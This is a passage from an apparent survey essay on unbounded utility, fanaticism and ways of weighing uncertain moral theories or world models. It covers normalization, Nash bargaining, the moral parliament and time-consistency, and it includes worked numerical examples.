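Christiano considers bounding utility by far the easiest option, but he points out that unboundedness is a claim about what someone prefers, so it isn't clear that that person can reject it. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utilities give up probabilities. He later became somewhat more sympathetic to giving up the dominance conditions instead.

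Several commenters on his post preferred to restrict the prospects, blaming the combination of unbounded utilities and probabilities that fall too slowly. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) shows that this approach is mathematically possible by extending Savage's theory and others to unbounded utility for prospects with a finite average.

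An agent's own credences may not meet that condition. One commenter considered an agent that gives some credence to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Such a program could pick a utility at random and then search for an outcome at least that good, which would produce a St Petersburg gamble for any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate. Christiano thought his own uncertainty about the number of happy people already had this form.

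Another suggestion was a leverage penalty, which lowers an agent's credence in a claim in proportion to the stakes. If a claim that N lives depend on the agent gets a credence of at most 1/N, it can't contribute more than one expected life. But infinitely many such claims, each contributing close to one life, would still add up to infinity, so the penalty would have to grow faster than the stakes. Christiano saw some reason to doubt that one decision affects an enormous number of people, but he didn't think that reason applied to the value of whole universes. If a universe contains that many people, they could all be making the same ordinary decisions, in which case even choosing a sandwich would have enormous stakes.

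### Any credence in an unbounded theory

Even someone whose own values are bounded may have to act recklessly if she is uncertain about morality. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that she and every theory she takes seriously rank simple prospects by expected utility. She also prefers prospect A to prospect B, they suppose, whenever every theory rates A at least as highly as B and at least one rates it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero. If one theory's function has no upper limit, neither does the sum, except in unusual cases where another theory's function cancels it out.

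This result holds for any positive weights, so no choice of common scale can solve the problem. Range normalization avoids the problem only by giving the unbounded utility function zero weight. The agent is then indifferent between two policies even when the theory with that function ranks one higher and every other theory ranks them equally.

The theorem is less secure for world models. Beckstead and Thomas note that their assumption about agreement is most plausible when every theory assigns the same probabilities to a prospect's outcomes, and world models disagree about those probabilities. But an agent that maximizes a credence-weighted sum has already accepted the form the theorem was meant to establish, so one unbounded model is enough to make its total unbounded.

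Baker examines several ways for someone who weighs moral theories by expected value to escape fanaticism, and finds problems with all of them. Requiring every moral theory to have bounded values fails because some plausible theories, such as the total view, have unbounded ones, and it is hard to see why a child's welfare should matter less because other children exist.

A risk-averse agent could give small probabilities less weight than expected value does. If it squares each probability, one in a million becomes one in a trillion. But stakes a million times larger would cancel this out, so reducing the weights helps only if the agent rounds small probabilities down to zero. Baker lists several objections to rounding. The agent would treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and an otherwise certain prize of one penny as a sure penny, and it could have cyclic preferences. Beckstead and Thomas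 add that almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so the result depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities.

Baker finds it more plausible to leave the theories unbounded and apply a bounded function to their values, such as 100 × tanh(x/100), which levels off at 100. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 5 on a moderate theory, but 5 and 1,000,000 on a fanatical theory with a credence of 0.00001. The second option has the higher expected value, about 15 to 10, but after the transformation the first is higher, about 10 to 5.

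He has two objections to this solution. First, suppose the agent has 49 per cent credence in a theory with 100,000 units at stake and 51 per cent in a theory with 10,000. Both amounts transform to almost exactly 100, so the agent follows the second theory, although the first has ten times as much at stake and is nearly as probable. Second, the agent should be unsure whether this much risk aversion is appropriate. If it also takes the stakes into account in settling that question, plain expected value may win because the stakes are far larger under it.

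The agent might instead exclude any theory it knows to be false, even if it gives that theory some credence. Baker accepts that someone may know that Pascal's mugger is lying, but denies that anyone knows every high-stakes moral theory to be false. Suppose someone rejects a theory because its stakes are just large enough to count as fanatical. She would probably have rejected a theory with very slightly smaller stakes too, even if it were true, so her judgement is too unreliable to count as knowledge. Exclusion may work better for world models, since Baker notes that outlandish factual hypotheses usually explain the evidence worse than ordinary ones. But many hypotheses about a very large universe are not outlandish, and nobody knows that all of them are false.

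Baker also rejects normalization because it makes decisions insensitive to real differences in stakes. He thinks these failures make maximizing expected value much less plausible than its rivals, such as the moral parliament, which avoid fanaticism because they don't add up stakes.

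## Setting the weights by bargaining

If an agent treats its world models as parties to a negotiation, each with its own utility function, it may be able to choose a policy without first finding a common scale, just as two people can agree on a price without working out which of them wants the deal more. Philosophers have developed this idea for moral theories, and most of it also applies to choosing from a list of policies that every model can evaluate.

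Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* distinguishes individual from collective normalizations. An individual normalization sets the scale of each utility function from that function alone, as range and variance normalization do. A collective normalization can also use the other functions and the credences. The random dictator baseline is collective because it depends on which policies the other models favour. Bargaining solutions are also collective.

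Bargaining still involves weights. If no available policy improves on the chosen one for one party without being worse for another, the chosen policy also maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, at least when the agent can randomize. With bargaining, the agent finds the policy first and the weights follow from it.

### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash published the best-known bargaining solution in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, which gives the utility dᵢ that each party would get if the negotiation failed. A party's gain from a policy is Uᵢ(π) − dᵢ. No party accepts a policy that leaves it below its disagreement utility, and among the remaining policies the solution is the one with the largest product of gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this to moral theories and raise each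 gain to the power of the agent's credence. With two models, the agent maximizes

(U₁(π) − d₁)^p₁ × (U₂(π) − d₂)^p₂.

Suppose we replace U₂ with aU₂ + b. The disagreement utility d₂ becomes ad₂ + b, so b cancels in the subtraction and a factors out of the bracket as a^p₂. This multiplies the product by the same amount for every policy, so the same policy still has the largest product. In a weighted sum, a would multiply only one of the two terms, which could change which policy has the largest sum.

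Nash proved that for parties with equal power, his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set them out:

- Rescaling a party's utility function does not change the result.
- No available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties with the same utility function and disagreement utility end up with the same utility.
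- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

Using credences as exponents relaxes the third condition by giving more probable models more bargaining power. Unlike under My Favorite Theory, splitting the compact model into two equally probable versions doesn't change the result, since x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

### A lottery between policies

In the ten-policy example, suppose the disagreement point is 0 under both models, which is what policies 6 to 9 achieve. Each of the ten policies then has a gain of 0 under at least one model. Every product of gains is therefore 0, which gives the agent no reason to choose any of the policies, so it needs to be able to randomize.

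Suppose the agent follows one of policies 1 to 5 with probability q and policy 10 with probability 1 − q. The expected gain is q under the compact model and 1,000(1 − q) under the expansive one, so the product is

q^0.6 × [1,000(1 − q)]^0.4.

This is largest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The agent therefore follows the compact model's policy with probability 0.6 and policy 10 with probability 0.4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories prefer different options out of two, and the disagreement point gives each theory its worst result, the agent chooses each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to its credence in that theory.

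The weights implied by this lottery make the agent indifferent between the two kinds of policy. They amount to multiplying the compact column by about 667, the break-even figure for the plain weighted sum. Whether policy 10 saved two lives or two billion, the multiplier would change to keep the sums equal, and the agent would use the same lottery. With only two serious options, the Nash solution is as insensitive to the size of the stakes as My Favorite Option.

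It becomes more sensitive when a compromise is available. Suppose another policy saves 0.7 lives under the compact model and 700 under the expansive one. The agent chooses this policy for certain at any credence in the expansive model from 0.3 to 0.7. Its result is much closer to the best than to the worst under each model, and the product is higher for a policy that does fairly well under both.

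Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get, so rescaling a utility function doesn't change the result either. In the original example, the agent would toss a fair coin between policy 10 and one of policies 1 to 5, because the usual version of the rule doesn't take credences into account. If the fractions were instead proportional to the credences, the agent would again use the 0.6 and 0.4 lottery.

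The two solutions also differ in whether removing an option that nobody chooses can change the result. When policy 10 is available, the usual Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the compromise, which achieves 70 per cent of the best result under each model. Without policy 10, the compromise is the best available policy under the expansive model but still achieves only 70 per cent of the best result under the compact one. To equalize the fractions, the agent must then follow one of policies 1 to 5 with a probability of about 0.23 and the compromise otherwise. The Nash solution would still select the compromise. Some game theorists defend the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's change by arguing that a party's aspirations depend on the best it could hope for, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this argument has about as much merit for moral theories as for people.

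### When the parties cannot agree

The result of a negotiation depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree, because a party that would lose little from failure is in a strong position. When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what would happen without a deal. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact of this kind for them. They consider using each theory's worst available result, a random dictator (letting one theory, chosen at random, decide), or a fixed default such as doing nothing. The table applies several possible disagreement points to the ten policies.

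| Disagreement point | Compact utility | Expansive utility | Probability of policies 1 to 5 | Probability of policy 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Random dictator | 0.6 | 400 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One of the ten policies at random | 0.5 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Continue with policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst result, with policy 11 available | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row includes policy 11 again, which loses nine lives under the compact model. Including it changes the choice, as it did under range normalization, because the result of a failed negotiation is now much worse under the compact model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar case, in which a grant-maker has three serious proposals and a fourth to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. The fourth proposal should not affect the choice among the other three. They suggest taking each theory's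 worst result only from options that no alternative beats under every theory. This would exclude policy 11, but they point out that range and variance normalization could use the same restriction.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a disagreement point they consider more principled. Each theory is assigned a share of the agent's resources in proportion to its credence, and if there is no deal, the agent spends each share as that theory recommends. For example, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. Giving her savings to a fertility charity is worth 10 on the total view and −10 on the anti-natalist view, while giving them to a contraception charity has the opposite values. If she gives half to each, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both views. Spending everything on mosquito nets is worth 3 on both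 views, so that is the deal. When no such deal is possible, the agent splits the money, which matches the common practice of dividing donations between causes.

A bad disagreement point can even make the Nash solution fanatical. Suppose the agent's credence in the expansive model is only 1 per cent, and a failed negotiation would mean a loss of L lives under the compact model but no loss under the expansive one. By Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, the agent chooses policy 10 for certain if L is above 99. Although the compact model has 99 per cent of the credence, disagreement would be so bad under that model that almost any agreement would be better.

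This differs from the fanaticism of a plain expected-value sum, because L would have to be just as large even if policy 10 saved a billion lives. A mugger could not win by promising more, but might win by making disagreement worse according to the more probable model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the approach is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximizing expected choice-worthiness, though not immune. They are also unsure whether fanaticism is a fault.

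### Which decisions to bargain over together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and in common-sense morality. The theories conflict on both choices, but the stakes are higher for the donation under the utilitarian theory and for the killing under common-sense morality.

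| Combined choice | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to trade, so Jenny tosses a coin for each choice. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If they bargain over both choices at once, each theory gives way on the choice that matters less according to it. Jenny then lets two die and reduces the risk of extinction, which has a value of 9 on both theories.

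The second result is plainly better, but it suggests that the theories should bargain over every choice Jenny will ever face, and she could never work out the outcome of that bargain. Any smaller set of choices seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, but nobody can settle every detail of a lifetime in advance.

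If that reply is right, the limit depends on an agent's computing power. An agent that can choose one policy covering every possible situation bargains over everything at once, so in theory Jenny's problem doesn't arise for it. An agent with less computing power has to bargain over smaller sets of decisions, so it may do worse under all of its models.

### Dividing a budget or tossing a coin

The Nash solution can seem attractive because it supports hedging. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or on animal welfare. If, on each theory, an extra pound does the same good however much he has already given, he must give everything to one cause to maximize expected value, unless the two are tied. With each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, the Nash solution divides the money in proportion to his credences.

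However, the Nash solution rates this split no higher than a lottery that gives all the money to poverty or all of it to animal welfare, with probabilities equal to the shares in the split. Both options have the same expected utility, and the Nash product depends only on expected utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, adds that people have the same desire to hedge when they are unsure about ordinary facts, where the Nash solution doesn't apply.

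This is a serious difficulty for world models, because uncertainty between them is at least partly about facts. Suppose the homeowner with a 0.5 per cent risk of fire treats "fire" and "no fire" as two parties, with each party's worst result as the disagreement point. Under the Nash solution, she would buy insurance with a probability of 0.5 per cent. Like range normalization, bargaining discards a comparison of utilities that she already has.

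In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness, the one that sets the scale by a feature such as variance. Their main reasons were the lotteries and Jenny's problem. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) leave open which of the two is better.

### The moral parliament

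Tomasik and Dai both appealed to a moral parliament, a less formal version of the same idea. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the agent acts on the result. Bostrom (2009) proposed the parliament after working on moral uncertainty with Toby Ord, but called it a kind of metaphor that was probably not exactly correct.

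*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) suggests a voting method in which the delegates expect a lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. The delegates don't know that the agent will instead take the option with the most votes. They bargain as they would before a real lottery, but the agent never has to act on an option that almost every delegate opposed.

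In the ten-policy example, 60 delegates would vote for one of policies 1 to 5 and 40 for policy 10, so the agent would follow the compact model. If the policy that saves 0.7 lives under one model and 700 under the other were available, everyone would vote for it, because the lottery the delegates expect would be worth only 0.6 lives to one side and 400 to the other.

Newberry and Ord think a parliament is better than expected value at finding compromises. Consider a policy that saves 0.45 lives under the compact model and 450 under the expansive one. Whatever the weights, either policy 1 or policy 10 has a higher weighted sum, but delegates who dislike both extremes might still settle on the compromise. However, if the agent can toss a coin between policies 1 and 10, it can expect to save 0.5 lives under the compact model and 500 under the expansive one. That is better under both models,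 so the compromise is attractive only to someone who objects to deciding by coin toss.

A parliament can also produce cycles. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Settling all decisions in a single vote would avoid inconsistent choices, but the delegates would then face the same intractable problem as Jenny. Newberry and Ord think this is almost unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism.

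### Can world models bargain?

These philosophers all treat the parties as moral theories and don't ask whether world models could bargain in the same way. There is reason to doubt that they could. Total and average utilitarianism can each value what happens in both a small universe and a large one, so they could agree that one will decide how to use the agent's resources if the universe is small, and the other if it is large. Dai's puzzle about trades between universes of different sizes concerns bargains like this.

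A world model's utility function may be defined only over that model's own states. The compact model's function is then undefined for outcomes in which the expansive model is true, so nothing in those outcomes can count as a loss or gain for the compact model. The agent could extend each function by assigning 0 to every outcome in which its model is false. But each function would then be constant across those outcomes, so the trade still could not produce a gain there.

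Bargaining can still be applied to the policies the models share, including what the agent does after each observation. Suppose a test identifies the true model 90 per cent of the time, whichever model that is. Following the test saves an expected 0.9 lives under the compact model and 900 under the expansive one, so with a disagreement point of 0, the Nash solution selects this policy at any credence from 10 to 90 per cent. If the test were perfect, following it would be the best policy under both models, and bargaining would be unnecessary.

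Bargaining would still work poorly with some world models. Greaves notes that the Nash solution gives almost no guidance once the agent has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. That theory's gain is always 0, so every product of gains is 0. World models can easily have this feature, for instance if the agent's actions have no effect on its utility. The agent could leave such a model out, as it can under range normalization. But if its policies differed by even a trillionth of a life under that model, the model would have bargaining power equal to its full credence, because rescaling a model's utilities doesn't change the Nash solution.

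Translation could make the wider trades possible. If the agent extended each utility function to the other model's states, both functions would assign values to outcomes whichever model is true. Each could keep its own unit, since the Nash solution doesn't need a common one. The parties would then be two sets of values rather than two world models, and the terms of any trade would depend on the translation the agent chose.

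## Whether the scale may change as evidence arrives

Most rules for setting a common scale use information that can change. The agent may lose some of its options, become more confident in one model, or discover that far more is at stake than it thought. It could recalculate the scale each time or keep the one it started with. Recalculating can lead the agent to make a series of choices that is worse under every model than another series it could have chosen, while keeping the original scale can leave it acting on beliefs it has given up.

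### A cycle among three options

Narrow rules recalculate most often because they set a new scale for each decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that any narrow rule based on a statistical feature can produce a cycle. Their example has three moral theories and three options.

| Option | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
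|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule has only one difference to equalize, whether it equalizes range or variance, so it follows the theories that have more total credence. Between A and B, R and T favour B, which wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between B and C, R and S favour C, which also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between C and A, S and T favour A, which wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The person therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

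The theories and credences stay the same, and only the available options change. Someone who starts with A might pay a small fee to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. She ends up with A again but has less money, which philosophers call a money pump. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that My Favorite Theory gives consistent choices over time, while its main rivals either face moral versions of the money pump or need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories.

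A broad rule, which sets the scale over all three options, avoids the cycle. The values of A, B and C have the same range and variance under all three theories, so the rule leaves them unchanged. The credence-weighted sums are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so the person ranks C first, B second and A last, and this ranking holds whichever two are available. The narrow rule reversed the choice between C and A because it did not count C's advantage of 2 under R as larger than A's advantage of 1 under each of the other theories.

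Discovering a new option can also change a choice. MacAskill and colleagues give an example using the Borda rule, which uses only each theory's ranking of the options. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option it beats and loses a point for every option that beats it, and the agent weights the totals by her credence in each theory. Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch to divert a runaway train from five people to one, or push a large man in front of it. Flipping the switch scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.4. She then discovers that she can flip the switch left or right, with the same effect. Each way of flipping it still scores 0.5, but doing nothing now scores 0.6, so she does nothing and the five people die.

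### Setting the scale before the evidence

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the cycle a reason to reject narrow rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. Their preferred rule equalizes the expected range or variance over all the sets of options the agent might face. It uses the agent's fundamental prior, so the scale doesn't change as the agent learns which options to expect.

They consider an objection to the fixed prior. Two people with different priors already have different scales, so it may seem harmless for one person's scale to differ between two decisions. They reply that a person whose scale could change might have to choose A while knowing that she would afterwards wish she had chosen B. They add that their arguments for variance normalization would work equally well with current probabilities, so someone could accept variance normalization but reject the fixed prior.

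How much this matters depends partly on what the scale is for. If it represents how the values truly compare, it shouldn't change just because the agent learns what options it has. If it is only a convention, revising it is not a factual mistake, but can still lead to a bad series of choices.

### When the universe turns out to be small

A fixed scale causes trouble when an agent learns that much less is at stake than it expected. Suppose the agent is unsure between a total view, on which the stakes grow with the size of the universe, and a rival view, on which they don't. It thinks the universe is equally likely to be small or large. The total view's stakes are 1 in the small universe and 1,000,000 in the large one, while the rival's are 1 in both.

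The total view's expected stakes are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000.5, and the rival's are 1. To equalize them, the agent divides the total view's utilities by 500,000.5. The total view then has stakes of about 0.000002 in the small universe and 2 in the large one. If the agent keeps this scale after learning that the universe is small, the total view outweighs the rival only if the agent's credence in it is above 99.9998 per cent. In the large universe, a credence just over one third is enough.

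Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. He pointed out that an agent that normalizes first and learns the size of the universe later will put almost all or almost none of its effort into total utilitarianism. How extreme the result is depends on how likely a large universe seemed when the agent normalized.

| Initial probability of a large universe | Total view's scaled stakes if small | Total view's scaled stakes if large |
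|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.000002 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 |

The rival's stakes are 1 throughout. Two agents with the same evidence today could therefore act very differently if one set its scale before a discovery in cosmology and the other after it.

Dai presented his own version of the puzzle in 2014. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best estimate when he wrote was a limit of about 10¹²⁰ operations. He imagines Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares much more about the near future. While they think it equally likely that the universe can support only 10¹²⁰ operations or at least 3^^^3, they can make a deal. If the limit is 10¹²⁰, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If the universe can support at least 3^^^3, Eve gives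 Tom $100,000. Tom accepts because extra resources in the larger universe would be worth so much to him.

Dai then considers one person who makes decisions through a moral parliament, in which delegates represent her moral theories. When she still thought unlimited computation was a real possibility, the delegates who care most about using cosmic resources well would have traded their votes in a limited universe for votes in a much larger one. Now that the universe seems limited, the delegates who care little about those resources control her decisions. This result is hard to accept, since a universe with 10¹²⁰ operations could still contain an enormous number of good lives.

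The puzzle made Dai more sceptical of the moral parliament, but he saw that if trades were forbidden, the person could choose one option even though every theory she takes seriously rates another at least as highly.

### A separate scale for each size

In reply, Armstrong proposed rescaling separately for each possible size of the universe. In the example, the agent would leave the total view's utilities unchanged if the universe is small and divide them by 1,000,000 if it is large. The total view would then have stakes of 1 in either universe, so learning the size would not change the view's influence relative to its rival.

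Armstrong noticed that rescaling separately doesn't give the same expected utility as rescaling once. He asked whether there was an obvious improvement and said he would think more about it. The difference is serious because dividing by one number in the small universe and another in the large one isn't a positive affine transformation, so it can change the preferences that the rescaled view implies.

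For example, suppose one project secures everything at stake in the small universe and nothing in the large one. Another secures 1 per cent of what is at stake in the large universe and nothing in the small one. On the total view, their expected values are 0.5 and 5,000. If each universe is rescaled separately, they become 0.5 and 0.005. Even an agent certain of the total view would then choose the first project, although the second is ten thousand times better on that view.

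Using separate scales also forfeits gains from trade. Suppose each view controls half the resources in both universes, and the value of resources is proportional to their amount. The table compares this division with two others.

| Division of resources | Total view's expected value | Rival view's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Half each in both universes | 250,000.25 | 0.5 |
| Rival controls the small universe, total view the large one | 500,000 | 0.5 |
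| The same, but the rival keeps 1 per cent of the large universe | 495,000 | 0.505 |

Compared with giving each view half of each universe, giving the rival all of the small universe and the total view all of the large one leaves the rival no worse off and almost exactly doubles the total view's expected value. If the rival also keeps 1 per cent of the large universe, both views do better than with the equal split. But at equal credence, separate scales give all three divisions the same weighted sum, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better ones.

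A single scale based on expected stakes favours the exchange, since each universe goes to the view with the larger scaled stakes there. The Nash bargaining solution is similar. If the disagreement point is an even split of both universes, the total view gets about three quarters of the large universe and none of the small one. The total view thus gets more of the large universe in return for its share of the small one. These terms are good for both views until the agent learns which universe it is in, so Dai's puzzle isn't simply a miscalculation.

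An agent with a utility function for each world model may be using separate scales without realizing it. If it lists "the total view in a small universe" and "the total view in a large universe" as two models and normalizes each, it has done what Armstrong suggested. It can avoid this by keeping one utility function for both universes. But if each function covers only its own model's states, that function assigns no value to resources in the other universe, so the agent doesn't give up any trades of this kind by using separate scales.

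### Foreseeable regret

In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong uses range normalization to combine one person's conflicting preferences about population ethics. The range for each utility function runs from the worst the person could do, according to that function, to the best. Dai asked whether the person should redo the calculation as they learn more, fix it now, or do it while pretending to know less than they do. Armstrong answered that the process is "completely time-inconsistent", so the person should do it only once, at a specific time. Dai objected that the person would then almost certainly regret it, and took this as a strong sign that something was wrong with the idea.

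Armstrong replied that any normalization based on differences in future expected value has this feature. He compared two utility functions, u and v. Within a day, u will become either 0 or 1, and later events can raise or lower it by at most 10⁻¹⁰. The value of v is 1 if the person repeats the same action every day for ten years, and 0 otherwise. Today both functions have a range of about 1. Two days later, the range of u is around 10⁻¹⁰, while the range of v is still 1 if she has kept up the routine. If she recalculated the scale then, a trivial change in u would count for as much as completing the ten years. Keeping the old scale seems much more sensible here.

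He also suggested that "regret" has an unusual meaning here, because it concerns the weights of preferences the person already holds. She could try to avoid the problem by imagining an idealized time in the past, behind a kind of veil of ignorance, but she would still have to pick a time. Or she could compare how strongly she approves or disapproves of concrete examples of each preference, but that would not correct for scope insensitivity, people's tendency to react about as strongly to a small number of victims as to a large one.

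Dai's further objection concerned ability. Suppose an ordinary person could use one eight-billionth of the universe to produce pleasure, while someone with unlimited ability could use all of it. For a utilitarian who values only pleasure, the second person's range is 8 billion times as large. On a utility function with strongly diminishing returns, it might be only 2 or 100 times as large. Setting the scale for unlimited ability would therefore reduce the weight of a unit of pleasure, relative to a unit on the other function, by a factor of 80 million to 4 billion.

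Dai found it strange that an AI should derive different values from two people who differ only in ability. Armstrong accepted this consequence and held that the range should include the full effect of what a person can do, which is huge if she is about to program an AI. But evidence often changes an agent's estimate of its own abilities, so including their full effect makes the date of the calculation matter even more.

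Dai preferred to keep options open, and would treat the procedure as a second-best choice for when time or competition forces a decision. That is reasonable for a civilization that can wait, but an agent that has to act in the meantime still needs a way to weigh its utility functions.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows what can go wrong when an agent doesn't keep to one scale. Suppose a person has equal credence in two moral theories, T₁ and T₂, and is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She thinks the argument is equally likely to favour either theory. Her options depend on which one it favours.

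| Argument favours | Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T₁ | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T₂ | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T₂ | Down | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, going up is better on the theory she now finds more probable. Narrow range and variance normalization both score going up at 0.6 and going down at 0.4, if the worse option on each theory counts as 0. She therefore goes up whatever she reads. My Favorite Theory, My Favorite Option and the Borda rule give the same result.

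She can evaluate her plan before she reads the argument. If T₁ is true, the argument favours it with probability 0.6, so "always go up" has an expected value on T₁ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while "always go down" has 4. The values on T₂ are the same. Her plan, "always go up", is therefore worse than "always go down" on both theories, and she can see this without comparing the theories.

Gustafsson considers the objection that the figure should be 0.5 rather than 0.6, because the truth of a moral theory may not seem to affect which arguments people publish. Using 0.5 would only make the plan worse, since its expected value would fall to 3. The objection is weak for world models anyway, because which model is true does affect what an agent observes.

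The weights in the expected-value sum show where the plan goes wrong. Write w₁ and w₂ for the weight of one unit on T₁ and T₂. After an argument for T₁, going up gains 1 on T₁ and loses 3 on T₂, so it has the higher expected value only if

0.6w₁ > 0.4 × 3w₂, or w₁ > 2w₂.

After an argument for T₂, it has the higher expected value only if w₂ > 2w₁. No fixed pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions. Narrow range normalization satisfies them by making w₁ three times w₂ after an argument for T₁ and a third of w₂ after an argument for T₂.

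It may seem contrived that the person's options depend on what she reads, so Gustafsson gives another version in which a separate random event determines them. A safe option, worth 6 on both theories, is always available. The alternative is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the random event determines which. Under the same rules, she takes the alternative whenever it is worth 7 on the more probable theory. If her credence in that theory is 0.6 after the argument, this plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always taking the safe option.

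Gustafsson argues that the problem affects every method that avoids comparing theories. Without a comparison, someone facing a single choice between up and down knows only that the theories disagree and that one is more probable, so it seems she has to follow the more probable one. If options she can no longer reach shouldn't matter, she must choose the same way when that choice is part of a longer sequence, and so she goes up both times.

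Bargaining between the theories over each choice separately does no better. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, the Nash solution is for her to go up with probability 0.6 each time. This has an expected value of 3.64 on each theory, still below 4.

If the scale depends on credences, it can also change when the options stay the same. This happens with the random dictator baseline in Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. In the ten-policy example, one compact unit counts for 1,500 expansive units when the compact model has a credence of 60 per cent, and for 9,000 if new evidence raises that credence to 90 per cent. The evidence should make the compact model more probable, but it also makes everything in that model matter six times as much relative to the expansive one.

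### Choosing the whole plan in advance

The person in Gustafsson's example could instead choose a plan before reading the argument and then keep to it, an approach known as resolute choice. Going up only after an argument for T₁ is worth 4.6 on T₁ and 2.8 on T₂, and going up only after an argument for T₂ is worth 2.8 on T₁ and 4.6 on T₂. The values of the four plans have the same range and variance on both theories, so at equal credence, normalizing by either one ranks the plans by their average value. "Always go down" ranks highest with an average of 4, compared with 3.7 for either plan that depends on the argument and 3.4 for "always go up".

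Gustafsson objects to combining My Favorite Theory with resolute choice because this would require the person to ignore new moral evidence and would give special authority to the moment when she made the plan. He adds that normalizing over whole plans would make her choice after reading one argument depend partly on the options she would have had after reading the other, although she can no longer reach them.

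The complaint about ignoring evidence is less convincing against normalization over whole plans. If the argument were going to raise her credence to 0.9 instead of 0.6, "always go up" would be worth 4.6 on both theories and would beat "always go down". Under the plan, she disregards the weaker argument only because a credence of 0.6 doesn't justify risking a loss of 3 to gain 1.

The objection to counting unreachable options is harder to answer. Two people could have the same credences and face the same choice, but act differently because of options that one of them might have had earlier. This may seem less strange for an agent that chooses a policy, since a policy already covers every situation, but that agent would have to accept the result of Dai's puzzle. In a small universe, it would keep giving the total view almost no influence, as its part of an exchange with a large universe that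 it knows doesn't exist.

Gustafsson's sequential argument doesn't count against broad variance normalization with a fixed prior, because that rule never changes the exchange rate. He rejects the rule instead because he finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the priors she had in the past. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the rule's defenders don't justify the weights they give to options.

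The defenders can point out that changing the weights as evidence arrives would bring back the problems of dynamic choice. This is a good reason to keep the weights fixed, but it doesn't show which prior to use.

### Rules that keep one exchange rate

Gustafsson accepts that maximizing expected value avoids both the worse plan and the dependence on unreachable options as long as the exchange rate between theories stays constant, even if that rate is arbitrary. He concludes that the rule might still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, unless rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory. Requiring certainty would be much less plausible for world models, since an agent's evidence often leaves more than one open.

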